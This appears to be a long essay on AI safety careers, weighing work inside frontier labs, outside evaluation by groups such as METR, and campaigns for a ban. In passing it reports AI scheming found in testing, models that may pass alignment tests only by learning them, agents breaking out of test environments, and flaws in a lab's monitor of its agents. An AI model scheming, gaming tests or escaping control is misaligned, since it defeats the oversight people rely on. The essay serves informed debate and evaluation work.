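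Amodei also admits that while a leading lab does more to raise its rivals' standards, being ahead accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works from behind, but less powerfully. That makes it hard to say how far ahead Anthropic should try to be. In second place it might keep most of its influence while doing less to accelerate the field, or other labs might not copy it at all. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks the overall record supports the strategy.

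Commercial pressure pushes safety-minded labs towards the frontier. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A month later, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if a law binds every lab equally, but until then Anthropic has a business reason to pursue what its chief executive wants the law to limit. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe, but he and the other founders would have most of the say in that judgment.

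### Working inside a lab

Few safety researchers will found a lab, but many could work at one. The recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some people in its audience could do more good at a frontier lab than anywhere else, but that some jobs there could be extremely harmful.

The main attraction of working inside a lab is access. A safety researcher there may be able to study models that nobody outside has seen, with more computing power and better information about how the lab trains and releases them. Someone who writes a safety policy can talk to the people who will have to follow it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by someone about to start on a lab's safety team, adds that insiders can make a difference more directly. An outsider's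 method protects people only if staff at the lab read about it, decide that it is worth changing their plans for, and use it. When the method comes from an insider, a manager has the job of persuading them. This matters more if advanced AI is close, because outside ideas have less time to reach the lab.

However, the same essay says that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs. One of them is AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered it, and the labs adopted it later. Access helps most with work that needs the newest models, and much less with theory or with publicly challenging a lab's decisions.

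80,000 Hours advises people to look for jobs in safety research, information security, some kinds of governance, and writing and carrying out safety policies. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, marketing, fundraising and making models more powerful, unless people trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It considers training ever larger models the most dangerous kind of work and refining finished models less dangerous. That distinction has since become less clear. In September 2024, a month after 80,000 Hours updated its advice, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its skill at reasoning to reinforcement learning after the initial training.

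Insiders may also get a say in the lab's decisions. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. As an employee, he could draft that document rather than criticise it from outside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he considers the objection that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, so better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight, but replies that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly written instructions, just as King Midas got what he wished for and everything he touched turned to gold.

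Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He says his decision to join doesn't depend on that. He thinks some safety researchers he knows are right to work at more harmful institutions, because he judges the choice by the difference each person makes.

Most employees have much less influence than someone drafting Claude's principles. 80,000 Hours says the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus.

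#### Ten people at a careless lab

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that even a careless lab is worth joining. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company in a rush that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. They have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their safety measures must use few resources (Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power) and must not inconvenience their colleagues, who would otherwise undo them.

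Within those limits, the ten could collect evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to build a model they would trust with further safety work. Shlegeris thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they were really thoughtful. Researchers elsewhere could help by designing methods that a small team can run on a small budget. If the careless company was also the leader, he thinks responsible labs further behind should perhaps prioritize research that company could use over making their own models safer.

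People with experience of large companies were less hopeful. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work undisturbed, though he thought the ten might manage to monitor the company's own use of its models after the fact. He guessed they would get about 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's 3%. Another reader pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which reportedly never got what it was promised. A company might also decide that safety researchers cause trouble and stop hiring them. One defender of the idea accepted that some of the ten would need more political savvy than AI safety people usually have.

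These objections are reasons to expect less from the ten employees, but not reasons to prefer having none. A small team that monitors a company's models might catch something nobody else was looking for. It is harder to say whether the same ten people could do more somewhere else.

Shlegeris says his argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people will already try to put reasonable safety measures in place. One more person makes less difference there, although it may still be a good place for research that other labs can use. Amodei's Race to the Top works by drawing safety-minded recruits to Anthropic, while Shlegeris wants at least a few of those recruits at every major lab, including the ones they would least like to work for. Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may already have too much of the field's talent, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" by adding to it.

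### Replaceability

If a safety researcher turns down a lab's offer, the lab will usually hire someone else, so the benefit of joining is smaller than the value of the work. Suppose a researcher would do work worth 10 points a year at a lab or 5 at a nonprofit, and the runner-up for the lab job would do work worth 8 there. If the researcher declines, the two together do work worth 13 points. If the researcher accepts, the total is 10 points plus the value of whatever the runner-up does instead. Joining is better only if the runner-up does other work worth more than 3 points.

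How replaceable people are depends on the job. The new lab employee writes that many more people want to work on labs' safety teams than the teams can hire. 80,000 Hours says these jobs can be very hard to fill, because they require great skill and sometimes years of experience. Both claims are plausible, since a job can attract hundreds of applicants of whom only two or three could do it well. Replaceability is therefore a bigger concern for a new graduate than for a leading specialist.

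People also use replaceability to excuse harmful work, arguing that someone else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. A company that makes someone an offer probably expects them to do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, so another good employee means more work gets done. And if someone believes a job is harmful, ordinary morality gives them a strong reason not to do it, even if another person will.

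The excuse that someone else would have done the same harm is especially suspicious when the person making it also claims credit for the benefits of their work, since a replacement might well have done the same good. Anyone who discounts the harm for this reason should also discount the good, unless they can explain why the harmful job and the beneficial one would attract such different replacements.

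One anonymous adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes argues that one person's effect on capabilities is tiny. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add one part in 6,000. But this treats every author as equally important, and the around eleven people who left OpenAI for Anthropic had built one of the world's leading labs within a few years. The adviser exempts labs and large funders from this argument, and 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical work.

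### Pay, loyalty and judgement

Working at a lab can also change what a person believes. Salaries are high, and employees usually earn shares gradually, so leaving early can cost them a lot of money. Their colleagues also chose to work there, and most are probably more optimistic about the company than its critics are. After a few years, an employee who joined to make the lab more careful may come to think its plans are careful enough. People tend to think they influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, though this can't be true of everyone.

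Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Each founder's full stake is roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May 2026, the part each founder keeps would be worth about $2.7 billion. The pledge is unusually generous, but the founders still have a lot of money to lose, and a founder who wants to fund good causes has another reason to want the shares to rise.

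Money also connects the labs to some of the people who give advice about them. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, and Wiblin notes that this would stop people from seeing him as independent wherever he worked. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. These ties are a reason to give more weight to the parts of his arguments that outsiders can check than to his judgement of Anthropic. They don't make his arguments wrong, and he had been thinking about AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

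Defenders of joining reply that views can change for good reasons. Carlsmith won't promise to resist every idea that brings him closer to his new colleagues, because they may be right about some things. Defenders also argue that staying outside doesn't remove the incentives, since many people in the field own shares in AI companies and a professional critic of the labs has a reputation to protect too.

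Still, both Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours take the danger seriously enough to recommend precautions. 80,000 Hours tells employees to keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with other people who worry about catastrophe, and keep enough savings to be able to quit. It also tells them to watch for changes in their role, since it has heard of companies steering applicants for safety roles towards other work. Carlsmith is trying to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving, or seeing Anthropic's shares fall.

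Savings make it possible to leave, but they don't help someone who no longer sees a reason to. A better precaution is to list in advance what the lab would have to do to make you resign, and to show the list to people outside the lab. They can then point out when the lab has done something on it, even if you have explained it away.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for pieces about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he spoke only for himself. He also publicly described his disagreements with the company, including that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than most of its staff seemed to be. He says that if the job stops him from writing what he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Readers can check whether he is still publishing and still disagrees with the company.

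## The case for checking the labs from outside

Joe Benton made the opposite move to Carlsmith's, leaving Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 with plans to join METR. Two weeks later, Benton (2026) explained the decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, publishing sooner than intended because another Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest. Benton did not accuse former colleagues of carelessness, and wrote that many of them are terrified of what they are building. They feel trapped, Benton wrote, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on.

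Benton argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, because each has too much to lose by falling behind. The labs could restrain themselves together, but they would need political support and protection from antitrust law. Benton doubts they will get either while outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. A lab could lose control of its systems, or set off a runaway acceleration in AI progress, without the public finding out. Benton therefore wants labs to disclose how fast their models are improving, report safety incidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessments of whether they follow adequate safety policies. Benton would consider even holding AI progress at its current pace a success.

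This kind of disclosure could also help Amodei's Race to the Top, which works only on practices that outsiders can see. Benton says much less about why better information would create the political will to slow down, and governments have ignored many well-documented dangers. But a legislature could hardly enforce a limit on the pace of AI development if nobody outside the labs could measure it.

### Reading what the labs publish

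Anyone can check a lab's public documents without its permission. Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch in 2024 to score labs on what they were doing to prevent a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute scores them on a larger scale in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators from public material and a questionnaire it sent to the companies. Eight outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

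Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The experts gave a D to xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, and a D- to Alibaba Cloud. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades. A C+ means little unless readers know what would have earned an A, and the institute that runs the index also campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. But the same graders scored every company, so the gap between Anthropic and Meta is harder to dismiss.

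Scores like these mostly measure disclosure. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for explaining how it acquires training data. Anthropic had listed public web pages, material from other companies, paid contractors, users who opted in and data it generated itself. The point is fair as a mark for openness, but readers can't tell whether the list is complete. A lab can also improve its score by writing more, without changing how it builds AI.

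### Testing models before release

A tester with access to the model can find problems that the lab's documents leave out. Apollo Research, a London group that looks for deception in AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models before release and can draw on official expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Neither organisation can stop a release, and both get early access only if the labs agree.

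Models are also becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not find the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions and chosen poorly what to measure. Anthropic had also supplied a little evidence that its progress was roughly on trend.

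By September METR was relying mainly on what Anthropic told it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR had already relied on a lab's own statements a year earlier. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that OpenAI's answers to a checklist had made METR more confident in its test results for GPT-5. This is sensible, because a company knows things about its model that no test will show. But a tester who depends on the lab's answers is no longer checking the lab independently.

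Testing before release may also come too late. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a lab, where staff can use an unreleased model for months to build its successor. In November 2025 METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. It tried this out in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

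### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The newsletter writer SE Gyges quotes the commitment in order to attack it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei wanted every frontier lab to do the same, and called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down.

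METR's team had started work by 15 October, when Anthropic announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with Accenture, a consulting firm that has a business partnership with Anthropic. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

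According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

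Anthropic gave itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to keep them independent. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November Amodei also proposed making embedded evaluators part of a law on frontier AI. Anthropic's arrangement remains voluntary until a government passes such a law.

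### METR's November reviews

On 5 November METR published two reviews based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. One estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the other examined what the company had said about that danger in its August Risk Report. METR had started work on 12 August, before Amodei made his commitment, and continued until 29 October.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was small, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

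Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures for computing power, and its own forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access. METR was therefore examining records that Anthropic had produced, with staff available to explain them.

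#### How much faster?

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

The public part of the evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks favour tasks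 with clear answers, so they show less about whether Anthropic has become faster at open-ended work.

Access to unreleased models changed this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace. The newer internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline, which release dates alone would not have allowed.

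METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI.

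In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how such a speedup could be compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

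Cotra divides progress into computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four means algorithms have to contribute three, triple their earlier pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and its growth has not sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the figure at roughly ten. The match with the poll is suggestive, but the calculation depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments are equally important.

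#### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold meant to give early warning of dramatic acceleration in AI progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from extra computing power or other resources.

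Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's published August Risk Report described a considerable speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

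METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is serious.

Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR more cautiously calls this "plausible", which seems right. Anthropic's policy uses its fastest earlier period as the baseline, but METR used an average from March 2024 to October 2025. Part of that period may have been unusually slow, and doubling a slow rate would not be enough to meet the threshold.

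#### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about acceleration. METR was able to say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

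The most important omission is the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, it may be more alarming than the estimate that progress has already doubled, but readers cannot check it without the analysis.

Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because a detailed account of how it accelerated its research would help less careful labs. The account would also help Anthropic's commercial competitors, so the company would have wanted to hide much of the same material even if it didn't care about safety. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition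 of getting the assessment, but wanted Congress to demand the full version. That would let someone besides METR judge the evidence without giving it to rival labs.

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic changed over the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, under an older agreement that gave them less access.

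| METR's work on Anthropic | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 test, September 2026 | Anthropic's scores and answers, plus ten business days of testing | Could edit the summary | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
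| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely but left it intact, then redacted heavily in November. The company had not necessarily become more secretive, since METR had seen much more in November and there was more that Anthropic wanted to hide. METR's report on its spring pilot with four labs, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had said that the redactions were unimportant to its conclusions except where noted. Deeper access can improve an evaluator's judgment but make it harder for others to check.

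METR was also going to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew that part of the plan midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders know about the withdrawal only because METR disclosed it, and they still don't know what the division was.

### Can METR be independent?

Gyges argued in September, before the November reviews, that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Gyges particularly objected to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee, because those supervisors have the government's backing and METR's staff would be at Anthropic only with the company's permission.

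METR's own disclosures are some of the best evidence for the complaint about closeness. It has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. For the November assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and had received an offer before turning it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

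Benton's move from Anthropic to METR shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Someone who has worked on a lab's safety team knows which questions to ask and which answers sound wrong, but is also likely to have friends there. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. METR could still keep a lab's recent employees off reviews of that lab, and bar reviewers from taking jobs there for a while afterwards.

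The financial ties are less direct. METR refuses cash from the labs, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among those that have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which labs sell use of their models. Gyges values this support at millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. The free tokens are the stronger example of a financial tie, because Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR would find much of its work harder without the tokens.

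METR's findings are a better test of its independence than its friendships are. The headline estimate is a weak test, because it agreed with what Amodei had been saying and might even appeal to investors. METR showed more independence when it contradicted Anthropic's public account of the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk. It found that Anthropic had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

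These criticisms make it hard to believe that METR simply says what Anthropic wants, but they don't rule out a subtler bias, in which METR criticises the details but gives the company the benefit of the doubt on the overall level of risk. The best way to check for that bias would be to have a second evaluator with the same access and fewer friends at Anthropic.

Gyges's point about staffing is stronger. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Amodei's September promise implies continuous checks on whether Anthropic keeps all its safety commitments. Two and a half people could investigate one question about acceleration, but they could not do that. METR's staff have argued that labs' unwillingness to share information limits them more than a lack of staff does. The cancelled check on computing power supports this view, because extra staff would not have made Anthropic provide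 the figures.

A small organisation that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March, and searched for weaknesses in its systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Labs can reasonably cite this risk when they limit access, though they can also use it as an excuse.

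METR can't force a lab to fix what it finds. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. At Anthropic, METR can publish its criticisms, say that the company has redacted something, or leave. METR could lose future access by doing any of these, as it acknowledged when it criticised the November redactions.

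A law could make access compulsory, but it would not settle what evaluators should check for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Accountants can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Cotra wants more of the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards by arguing over it. Anthropic's redactions in November withheld most of the best evidence from the public.

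## The case for refusing to work with the labs

Benton left Anthropic to check it from outside. Others in the AI safety community think nobody who takes the danger seriously should work at a frontier lab, and some of them want governments to ban what the labs are trying to build.

In 2025, Joe Rogero, who writes for MIRI, argued against taking a job at a lab. Rogero argues that a lab's main product is research that makes AI more capable, and that no lab has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people. Rogero thinks that until one does, this research brings human extinction closer, so helping with it is probably among the worst mistakes anyone could make.

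Rogero argues against joining a lab even to do only safety research, because labs use that research to build better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots easier to sell. Scalable oversight, in the form many labs plan, needs AI systems at least as good as human researchers, so a lab would have to build them before it had solved alignment. Even a test for dangerous capabilities gives developers a score to improve. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research, but thinks it is far too little and that one more researcher would hardly change that.

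These examples show that safety research can speed up capabilities, but not how often it does. Monitoring a model for sabotage adds much less to what the model can do than learning from human feedback did, and a researcher could choose a job with that in mind.

Rogero also doubts that safety staff can redirect a lab. They would have to win influence in an organisation already committed to speed without coming to share its outlook, then get it to act against its financial interests and survive the backlash long enough to matter. Rogero thinks safety-minded people at OpenAI already tried this and lost. Rogero asks which lab would notice that its plan was failing and stop, rather than which has the best plan, and thinks none of them would.

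### Four reasons from Remmelt Ellen

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, goes further than Rogero. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Ellen argues that safety research inside a lab does more harm than good, and gives four reasons.

One argument for refusing is that safety researchers can't catch up with the engineers, who keep making models more complicated and connecting them to more of the outside world. Ellen thinks nobody will find general methods for containing everything that could result. Another argument is that safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. It helps the lab's products, and a researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues ideas for building it.

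Ellen also argues that competition changes the job after someone has accepted it. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, DeepMind merged with Google Brain, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can order safety researchers to do work they never signed up for. People who work long hours among well-paid colleagues also find it hard to keep an independent view of the risks.

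The last reason is "safety-washing". A lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. This is the most troubling of the four reasons for a talented safety researcher, because good work makes the problem worse. The argument resembles Amodei's Race to the Top in that both he and Ellen think a reputation for safety attracts recruits. Amodei expects rivals to respond by becoming safer, while Ellen expects the lab to use its new recruits to build more powerful AI, though both can happen at once.

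Someone who refuses a lab job can still work with the labs. Rogero recommends policy work above all, but also suggests METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research to people who want to use their machine learning skills. All three have worked with labs, and METR now has staff with desks at Anthropic. Ellen's worry about safety-washing applies to these organizations too, since a lab can advertise an outside evaluation as easily as its own research.

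### MIRI gives up on a technical solution

MIRI spent two decades trying to solve the alignment problem, which it now wants governments to postpone. MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update that its founders first set out to build advanced AI themselves, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Its last big research push began in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

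Two developments in 2023 persuaded MIRI to put policy and public communication ahead of research. GPT-4 was more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, which left less time for a technical solution. In a poll that autumn, the median guess among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was.

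MIRI wrote that the policy efforts in its new strategy seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed worse. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, publicly disagreed with the strategy and thought MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. Thiergart expected more from making technical arguments to government advisers and lab decision-makers than from counting on major regulation within three years. Almost three years later, no government has halted frontier AI development, though far more politicians now discuss the idea.

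MIRI also began to speak more bluntly. In May 2024 it announced that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI 2024). In the meantime it wanted governments and labs to build an "off switch", the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to stop development quickly if they later decided to. People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, explaining that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but published a watered-down version of their views. Soares had done something similar in 2015, when he publicly welcomed OpenAI more warmly than he felt.

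In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers have little control over which goals a modern AI system ends up with, because they adjust billions of numbers until it performs well in training rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In their view, an AI much smarter than people would pursue whatever goals it had, and people would be an obstacle. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with such an AI.

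If even a careful company would kill everyone by building superintelligent AI, it hardly matters which lab builds it first. That removes most of the case for a safety-minded competitor. If alignment is instead difficult but possible, a lab that spends six extra months on it might succeed where another would fail. Much of the disagreement about working at labs is over which of these is true.

The book became a bestseller, and Yudkowsky and colleagues report that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. This kind of attention is the lowest grade of influence, and it is influence on politicians rather than labs. According to MIRI (2025), its staff also had many conversations with policymakers in 2025 and drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI had already compared several ways governments might respond to AI and found that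 only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

MIRI doesn't want the halt to last forever, and says never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to make humans smarter, then leave the alignment problem to those smarter humans.

### Petitions, blockades and hunger strikes

The Future of Life Institute tried to gather much wider support for a ban. Its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist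 Steve Bannon.

The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, while the new statement set conditions instead of a date. The statement was short enough for people who agree on little else to sign, but it left open how a regulator would recognise a project aimed at superintelligence and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

The campaign became more urgent after AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the pro-ban lobbying group ControlAI, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that September. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls but wanted practical measures to follow.

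Protest groups put pressure on the labs more directly. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises lawful demonstrations. It wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public has democratic control over them. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. MIRI leaves protesting to such groups because it thinks they do it better, though some MIRI staff take part as individuals.

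In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop its work on advanced AI. He went without food for about a month. Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi demanded only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major lab agreed to stop too.

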